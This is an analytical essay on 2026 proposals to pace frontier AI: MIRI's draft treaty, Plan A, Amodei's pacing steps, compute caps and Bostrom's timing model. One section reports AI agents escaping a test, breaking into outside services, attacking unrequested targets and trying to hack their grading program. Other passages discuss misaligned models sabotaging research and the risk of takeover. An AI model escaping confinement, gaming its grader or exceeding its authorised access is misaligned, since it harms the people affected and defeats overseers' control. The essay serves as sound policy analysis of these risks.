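If someone hid 1,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (about 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic), the chips would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues get 11.7 days because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and less idle time. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored under the treaty, would take about five years at the slower rate and two at the faster one. Few people would attempt a training run that long, so the limit on hardware seems to work.

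If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after three years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger (3 × 3 × 3) did at the start. That is equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the older methods, more than the 10²⁵ that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. The owner of 16 hidden chips could match the results of the original 10²⁴ run in about 67 days instead of five years.

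Officials could cut both limits by two-thirds each year, but they would eventually have to inspect home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this could be done and think it would be wrong to try. Progress is also uneven. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing about sevenfold by itself. Another invention like that could make the limits ineffective before officials could revise them.

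The draft therefore bans or restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

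To enforce this part of the treaty, officials would interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. The draft's commentary estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Monitoring that many people seems manageable, but the count leaves out AI systems that could do research themselves. Scher and colleagues thought the models of mid-2025 could not yet do much to advance AI research. They warned that once models could, the treaty would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive. Amodei thinks that AI systems have now begun to build their successors. If he is right, governments adopting the draft today would have to supervise what people ask existing models to do, and the draft says little about how.

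### What inspectors could find

Only large clusters are easy to find. The table uses the same computing speed as the example above and adds the timetable that Scher and colleagues suggest for registering existing clusters.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Useful ways for other countries to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
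| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, informers |
| 100 | 289 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, informers |
| 16 | 5 years | Year 2 | Sales records, watching the black market, informers |

On this timetable, inspectors would find each cluster of 1,000 chips or fewer shortly before it could finish a banned run, even at the higher speed that Scher and colleagues assume. The largest clusters could break the limit within hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. The treaty text gives countries only 120 days to register everything, which looks optimistic compared with the two-year search.

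The mid-sized sites in the table would be hard to detect. A thousand H100s use about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which would not stand out from space. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would fill a hundred hidden sites of that size. Sales records are little help in finding smuggled chips, so inspectors would depend on informers, to whom the draft treaty offers asylum.

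Inspectors could also visit the right building and fail to recognize that a model was being trained. Companies increasingly improve a model by letting it attempt many tasks and rewarding its successes. Much of the computing for this consists of running the model, so it looks more like ordinary use than older kinds of training did. Chips that reliably report their own activity would help, but Scher and colleagues think these are two to five years away.

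Another weakness is that the draft allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a secret project. The inspections are lighter there because no government would sign otherwise.

### Enforcement, and how governments could abuse it

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But because the council needs consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would still look suspicious, and the draft assumes that both countries will keep spying on each other.

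Members would normally try trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. If those failed, a member could sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents, the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran is much weaker than China or the United States. An attack on Chinese or American data centres could start a nuclear war, so compliance by these two leading members would depend mostly on each believing that superintelligence would kill its own people too.

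A strong country could easily abuse these powers against a weak one. The draft treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. A country outside the treaty could therefore be attacked for training a model weaker than many already in use. The council would review the attack afterwards, but presumably by consensus again, which would let either superpower veto a finding against itself.

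Governments could also misuse the treaty at home, since it would give them reasons to watch researchers and decide what they may publish. Scher and colleagues concede this and suggest narrow powers, openness and oversight by several countries. They also argue that racing is the greater threat to freedom, because an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This argument is hard to reconcile with their expectation that a superintelligence built soon would be misaligned, because then nobody would control it, not even its builders. It is more persuasive to someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed and fears whoever would own the superintelligence.

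### When the ban would end

The treaty would have no expiry date, and the draft text sets no conditions for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest some separately: a record of solving alignment problems over several years; agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence; strong controls on misuse; and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build it. They think this could take decades, though they allow that even five years might reduce the risk substantially. They do not include public consent, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for.

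These conditions may be impossible to meet in a way that would satisfy MIRI. Success with weaker models can't prove that a method will work on a superintelligence, and the ban stops anyone from building one to find out. Researchers would eventually have to make an inference from one to the other, which is just what Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can safely do today. More time might give them a theory good enough to justify it. (Some advocates would also use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that abler people could work on the problem.)

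A country could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build a superintelligence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but left these out of the draft treaty.

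### Plan A

Others who fear superintelligence would rather manage its development than stop it for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments make a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast.

Like MIRI's plan, this one begins with a search for chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, the group thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of the chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment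 inside guarded buildings, with connections too slow for anyone to copy the models out. If the AIs failed to solve alignment, the pause could continue indefinitely.

On research, the MIRI draft would ban dangerous methods, while Kokotajlo's Plan A would have companies publish almost everything about how they train their models. Outsiders could then spot unsafe practices, and rival companies and countries could catch up, so that no small group would control the most powerful AI.

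The case for moving faster is partly a criticism of MIRI's timetable. Astral Codex Ten notes that arms agreements often don't last. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last big nuclear treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Someone using the missing 1.5% of chips might build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Better chips and methods would also make cheating easier every year, unless governments suppressed research more and more harshly. These problems count against a halt lasting several decades, even if a ban on research would keep the treaty effective for longer.

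Plan A has its own serious weakness, because computing power would keep growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement five times as fast. If the deal broke down, a burst that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, leaving people very little time to react.

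The group would deter cheating by making it ruinous. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If either country caught the other breaking the agreement, it would destroy the other's computers. Davidson doubts that the victim would go through with this. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in a nuclear standoff would here stop the victim from punishing the cheat, because the victim would lose its own data centres in return. The cheat might also have copied its best models elsewhere by then. Plan A puts factories and robots under the same threat, so carrying out the threat could destroy most of both economies.

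Davidson would limit chips first and let methods improve slowly. If that proved to be a mistake, governments could build more chips, but they would be very reluctant to destroy a large stock they already had. The MIRI draft is less exposed to this problem because it lets the council cap chip production, though it leaves existing chips in place.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, and he thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then. That is higher than the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. He defends the plan by arguing that every alternative is worse. Whether that is true of MIRI's draft depends on whether a halt could last long enough to be useful.

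### Whether China would take part

The draft treaty would achieve little without China. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If the two countries made a deal but did not enforce it elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

China has been willing to discuss the dangers. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of this commits China to stop training any AI system or to let American inspectors into its data centres. It has also been building its own chip industry and, if the smuggling estimates are right,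 acquiring large numbers of chips that American officials tried to keep from it.

Astral Codex Ten argues that China might still accept because it shares the fear of losing control and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. That gain also makes the deal hard to sell in Washington. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by offering access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions the United States is least likely to make. If the terms preserved a decisive American lead, China would see them as containment. Davidson, who is otherwise sympathetic to the plan, worries that if the deal broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed.

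MIRI's draft would give China less, since it would stop everyone's research instead of making it public. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of America's lead as a drawback. Better inspection would not settle this dispute, because both governments could fully trust the inspectors and still disagree about who should be ahead when the halt begins.

Scher and colleagues say that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but MIRI expects that a crisis or a near miss could change this quickly. Until then, it suggests smaller steps: a joint promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, secure lines between officials, advance notice of large training runs, and finally limits that each side can check. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should instead regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes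 China's progress largely follows America's, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

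## The 2026 proposals by AI companies and their staff to slow the pace

MIRI and the AI Futures Project wrote their plans for governments. In 2026, people inside the AI companies also began to ask for a slower pace. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, Anthropic urged the top labs on 4 June to consider a coordinated pause because AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors.

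### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking only that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By automated development they meant AI systems doing AI research. They warned that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together.

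As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked for preparations, not for a slower pace now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) likewise describes tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. An engineer could sign and still want to go at full speed until some later warning. This probably made the statement easier to sign, and it makes the number of signatures poor evidence of how many employees want a slowdown.

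The list eventually reached 1,386 names. Nearly half of the first day's signatories worked at Anthropic, and about a quarter signed anonymously. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company.

The personal comments beneath the statement show some disagreement about what should come next. Sutskever wrote that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. He had signed partly to help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That is a sensible reason to sign publicly in an assurance game, where each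 developer would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same.

### Amodei's three steps

In 2023, Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense. On 12 September he went further than the others, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces the next AI.

The other was the incident at OpenAI that summer. The agents that escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He says some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

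Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable. He thinks that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for either figure. His point that this was not just one company's carelessness is stronger, since Anthropic and others had similar but milder incidents. A sceptic could also find the incident somewhat reassuring, because it happened early enough for people to learn from it.

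His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, roughly the access that an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
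3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. The second and third steps depend on the first, because no company can rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check whether the rival is keeping it. Evaluators who visit only to test a finished model would miss how the company had already used it internally.

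Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Nvidia sells most of the chips that a slowdown would affect. Some people who want faster progress also liked the idea, including Rao (2026) in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

### Five principles for a law

In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

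1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one in-house, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or in-house use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The arrangement that Anthropic adopted voluntarily becomes compulsory.
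4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits before it uses a much stronger model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reach certain levels of capability, a company cannot train or deploy them without matching gains in safety and security.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, not something that either happens or doesn't. AI has helped with small parts of AI research for years. At the other extreme, each model would build its successor with nobody involved or able to follow what was happening. He wants a line somewhere in between, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

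A waiting period is easier to define than a ban on "too much" automation, but officials would still have to decide which models are much stronger and which uses count as research. A company might also release many small improvements, each too small to trigger the wait. Lifland, who welcomes the idea, calls it generous to assume that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that people should still be able to sue a company for harm it causes by carelessness, even if it followed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

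Lifland supports the first three principles, although he expects disputes over blocked models because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risk. He disagrees with Amodei about the fifth and would rather limit the computing used for research.

### What Anthropic did without a law

The essay also lists what Anthropic has done on its own. Parekh summarises the main steps.

| Step | When | Length or size |
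|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Promised in September; work has begun | Ongoing |
| Later start to pre-training the next model | Moved from November to January | At least six weeks |
| Wait before a new frontier model helps with capability research | Announced on 30 November | First 14 days after training |
| No general release of new frontier models | Announced on 30 November | Until the filters against misuse improve |
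| Technical staff moved to alignment, security and safeguards | Dozens already moved, others moving | Over 100 more people |
| Repairs to the company's own computer security | Reported on 30 November | Over 18,000 problems found and fixed |

Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. Safety and security researchers may use a new model during the 14 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also said no security incident had caused the training delay and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

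### Why six weeks may delay dangerous AI by only a few days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's modelling, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

The main reason is that Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. Its staff can still improve their methods, run smaller experiments and prepare data. When pre-training starts in January, they can use whatever they have learned since November. But they lose six weeks of help from the new model.

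A simplified calculation (not Lifland's own) shows how small that loss can be. If the new model would make research 5% faster, 42 days of work with the old model would take 40 days with the new one, so a 42-day delay sets researchers back by two days. In general, if a new model makes research *s* times as fast, doing without it for *D* days sets research back by *D* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Loss from a 42-day delay |
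|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days |
| 8% | 3 days |
| 50% | 14 days |
| 100% | 21 days |

In this simple version, Lifland's 2–3 days corresponds to a speed-up of about 5–8%. The same six weeks would slow progress much more once each new model sped up research a lot. That is a reason to save some of a limited delay for later, though a company that waits for the perfect moment may recognise it too late.

The 14-day wait is shorter than the six-week delay, but Anthropic would repeat it for every model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that repeating the wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay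 superintelligence by 37 days. They similarly attribute the small effect to researchers continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

Häggström finds 14 days almost absurdly short. He supposes there might be six more generations of models before AI reaches the most dangerous level, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by at most 84 days, and by less if, as expected, some capability research continued during them.

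Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not gain that much time, even with the 60 days he suggests for a law. All these estimates come from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. But the point about research continuing does not depend on the exact numbers.

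Still, the six weeks should be judged by more than how long they postpone dangerous AI. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Closing a security hole that a foreign intelligence service would have used to copy the weights may be worth far more than three days of delay. Lifland also thinks the 14-day wait is useful because it lets a company practise this kind of pacing.

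### Limiting computing instead of waiting

The draft rules that the AI Futures Project published in August would limit research directly. In one version, companies would have to reserve nearly all their computing for outside customers and safety research. Other researchers would have fewer chips to test ideas on, so they would learn more slowly.

Companies would have reasons to evade these shares. One could sell computing to a friendly firm, have it produce training data and buy the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. Another company might describe capability research as safety research, and the same experiment is often both. So the group would require companies to publish the code and results of work in the safety share, with a few exceptions. A company that did capability research there would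 then be paying for results that all its competitors could use.

If companies must publish everything, they may keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the findings less useful. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once auditors had learned how to handle the exceptions.

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a simpler design in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly report how they use their computing, and an independent auditor would check the reports. Each company would then limit capability research to a fixed share of its computing. A 15% cap would cut the computing for such research by more than three quarters at the company in their example, which now uses 64% of its computing for it. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the burst of AI self-improvement by about a year.

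| Measure | Estimated delay | What arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pre-training | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
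| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing for capability research | About a year | Rapid AI self-improvement |

These rows describe different milestones, so they cannot be compared exactly, but the computing cap is much stronger than the first measure. One company has already taken the first measure, while a cap would need every leading American company to take part. Larsen and Dean still think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something like Plan A or the MIRI treaty.

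Audited reports also matter for the waiting period, because a company could promise not to use a new model for research and then do so on unmonitored chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives this as the main reason for making the reports a first step, since inspectors would need them to enforce nearly any limit on research short of switching the chips off.

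It may be best to have both a cap on AI R&D compute and a wait before new models are deployed. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), the cap slows research immediately, while the wait has more long-term benefits. A wait also postpones the moment when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to object to a wait, because if they are right, little would be lost by waiting.

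### Limits on risk and on pre-training

In August the AI Futures Project thought the best rule, if officials could apply it well, would directly limit each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors. The suggested ceiling of 1% a month would still allow a large risk, since three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. The group chose the figure because it guessed that a full-speed race carried a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that the United States could reduce this to around 40% while staying ahead of China.

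A big advantage of limiting risk instead of computing is that companies gain by choosing safer methods. A company that catches a model misbehaving has a reason to withdraw it instead of merely working more slowly. But assessors would have to put a number on a risk that nobody knows how to measure, while companies pressed them for a lower one. A government could also use a vague risk estimate to punish a company it disliked. By December Lifland was advising against this approach for now, which seems right until assessors have a better record.

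OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested another target, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, quote his call for common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements made after pre-training. Companies could also game it. Larsen and colleagues note that a model could be very capable without ever using the letter "Z", yet score badly on ordinary text. They would accept a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme.

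### Whether the companies can be trusted

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that a leading company wants rules it can afford and its rivals can't. Evaluators, audits and risk assessments do cost money, and a newcomer approaching the frontier would have less money than Anthropic.

The plan's details only partly support this charge. Companies well behind the frontier would be exempt, and a limit on the strongest models hurts the leader most because others can catch up while it applies. Amodei also wants to preserve states' powers and people's right to sue, which companies usually try to weaken. But a company with many lawyers can handle all of this more easily than a small one. The rules most likely to protect Anthropic are those that impose fixed costs, and Congress could reduce those costs for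 smaller developers without dropping the limit on the pace of development.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the AI industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He thinks people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Karpf was writing about the September plan. The November plan meets his objection in part, since it would let the government block a model. Much would depend on who licensed and paid the evaluators, because an evaluator that could lose its place by annoying the company would not be very independent.

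Some people doubt that Anthropic's delay is real. In the forum comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one person asks whether the company had just finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Another replies that a false public claim would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward. A third points to Anthropic's reassignment of researchers, which is costly if it lasts. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected ruinous costs.

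Outsiders cannot tell from any of this what Anthropic would have done without the delay. Audited reports of its computing use in the months before and after would help a lot, because they would show whether the chips had moved to safety work or to another kind of capability research. The evaluators already inside the company might be able to check this if they could publish their findings.

### When slowing down together may be illegal

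Competition law complicates the second of Amodei's steps. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products or limit output, because customers then pay more or get less. A private agreement among AI companies not to train better models can look like such a deal, whatever their motives. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult.

The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

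Several leaders can publicly support the same policy without secretly agreeing to do so, and a company can delay its own training without agreeing with anyone. Collusion is a greater concern with the request by state lawmakers, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website, that all the frontier labs immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework. A law would avoid most of this difficulty because each company would be obeying the government instead of a rival. It would also bind companies that didn't want to slow down. This is a good reason to prefer Amodei's November plan to the voluntary agreement he proposed in September, although Congress may take longer to act than the companies would.

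### Whether the United States would lose its lead

The most common objection to a domestic slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6–12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of 4–8 months in raw capabilities, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies learn much by training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, and by using methods discovered in America. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have less to learn from them.

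Slowing down might even protect America's lead over China. American companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models' weights, so if they race to build a much stronger model, China may get it soon afterwards. If they had more time to improve security, they might be further ahead when it mattered. This argument applies only if they use the time that way, as Anthropic says it is doing.

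Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the US lead over China should be measured in computing power rather than months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China. As AI takes over more of the research, extra chips will do the work of extra researchers, so the country with more chips can move faster when it needs to. A cap on computing for research would leave those chips in place, serving customers, and the government could lift the cap quickly if China drew close. The argument is much weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.

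Amodei would tighten those controls while seeking cooperation with China. Each policy makes sense alone, but Beijing may see the combination as an attempt to make America's lead permanent, a complaint Friedman also expects about Plan A.

Amodei also thinks a complete stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A commenter on the announcement of the delay argues that a company should not stop alone and let a rival win the race if it thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds the technology and a 60% chance if the rival does. The problem with this argument is that every company can believe it is the safer one to build the technology.

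Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a way around the dilemma. One company would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite others to join. If they did not, it would start training again. The company might lose a few months of its lead, but it would learn whether its rivals were serious about slowing down. Irving admits that the company would have to decide whether to resume based on ambiguous evidence, which companies are not used to doing. The AI Futures Project proposes a similar plan for the American government, which would pause research, try hard to reach an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race.

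Lifland thinks a lead of a few months cannot solve the main problem, because many years of slowdown are necessary and only an international agreement could provide them. Amodei appears to believe that good choices in the United States could be nearly enough. If Lifland is right about how hard alignment is, even a well-run American slowdown would mostly be useful for getting an agreement.

### How the White House responded

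The American government had favoured voluntary arrangements before the summer. R&D World reported in June that the government wanted 30 days to examine frontier models before companies released them. Parekh recalls that Washington dismissed Amodei's September appeal as a hoax.

It nevertheless moved some way towards the first and third of his steps. In September, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House began work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this in his second essay. He also wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

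The hotline resembles one of the smaller steps that MIRI suggested for the time before a treaty. If escaped agents from an American company broke into Chinese computers, American officials could quickly explain that it was an accident and not a US government attack. The two governments could also warn each other about a fault that both countries' models might share. But a hotline would not limit training, and a government might hesitate to report an incident that revealed how far its companies had got.

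Amodei's waiting period and the power to block a model would probably need an act of Congress. Control of Congress changes in January, when Anthropic may start training its next model.

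## Nick Bostrom's calculation of what delay costs

Most of the argument so far has been about how much extra time would improve safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how many people would die during the wait. His earlier work did much to make human extinction a serious subject, so some readers were shocked that he now thinks even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He would move quickly towards AI that could become superintelligent, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

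People who want a halt sometimes compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a risky operation for severe heart disease. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but may also die waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone alive today will also die if nobody does. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

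### Whose lives he counts

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his replies to comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse this view by itself but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

Bostrom assumes that people would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence, roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). In his model, if the launch of superintelligence succeeds, everyone permanently has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives them 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. He also assumes that safety research lowers the chance of failure by a steady percentage each year.

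The best launch date differs among people alive now. Someone old, sick or poor has less to lose and may not survive a long wait, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for better odds. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore mean launching sooner. One objection is that someone who has lived seventy years has already had a full life, so the young should come first. Bostrom thinks extra years in old age seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

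### A simplified version of the calculation

Let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, L₀ the years people have left without it, and L₁ the years they have left if it goes well. Launching now gives people more years on average than never launching if

(1 − *p*) × L₁ > L₀

With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, this holds whenever *p* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, making L₁ 60, it would hold whenever *p* was below 33%.

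Governments and companies could also launch later. Let *m* be the share of people who die in a year, and suppose that research lowers the risk from *p* to *q* in that time. If we ignore the year of ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait, waiting pays when

(1 − *m*) × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

When *m* is small, the risk must therefore fall by more than about (1 − *p*) × *m* during the year. The factor (1 − *p*) is included because people who die waiting lose a long life only if the launch would have worked.

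If the risk is 20% and 1% of people die each year, it must fall by more than 0.8 percentage points, to below 19.2%.

| Risk now | Fall needed if 1% of people die each year | Fall needed if 2.5% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 points | 2.4 points |
| 20% | 0.8 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 1.25 points |
| 80% | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

If 1% of people die each year and the risk from AI is 5%, waiting is justified only if researchers remove nearly a fifth of that risk each year. If the risk is 80%, they need to remove only one four-hundredth of it each year.

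Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live. But about 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the eight billion people alive. Most people are still far from old age, so their deaths would come late in those 40 years. His assumption therefore overstates deaths during a short delay about threefold.

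The assumed mortality rate greatly changes the result in some cases. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Bostrom's full formula then gives a best delay of about eight months, but with 1% mortality it gives more than eight years. The lower rate is more accurate for a delay of that length, even as today's population ages.

### How long Bostrom would wait

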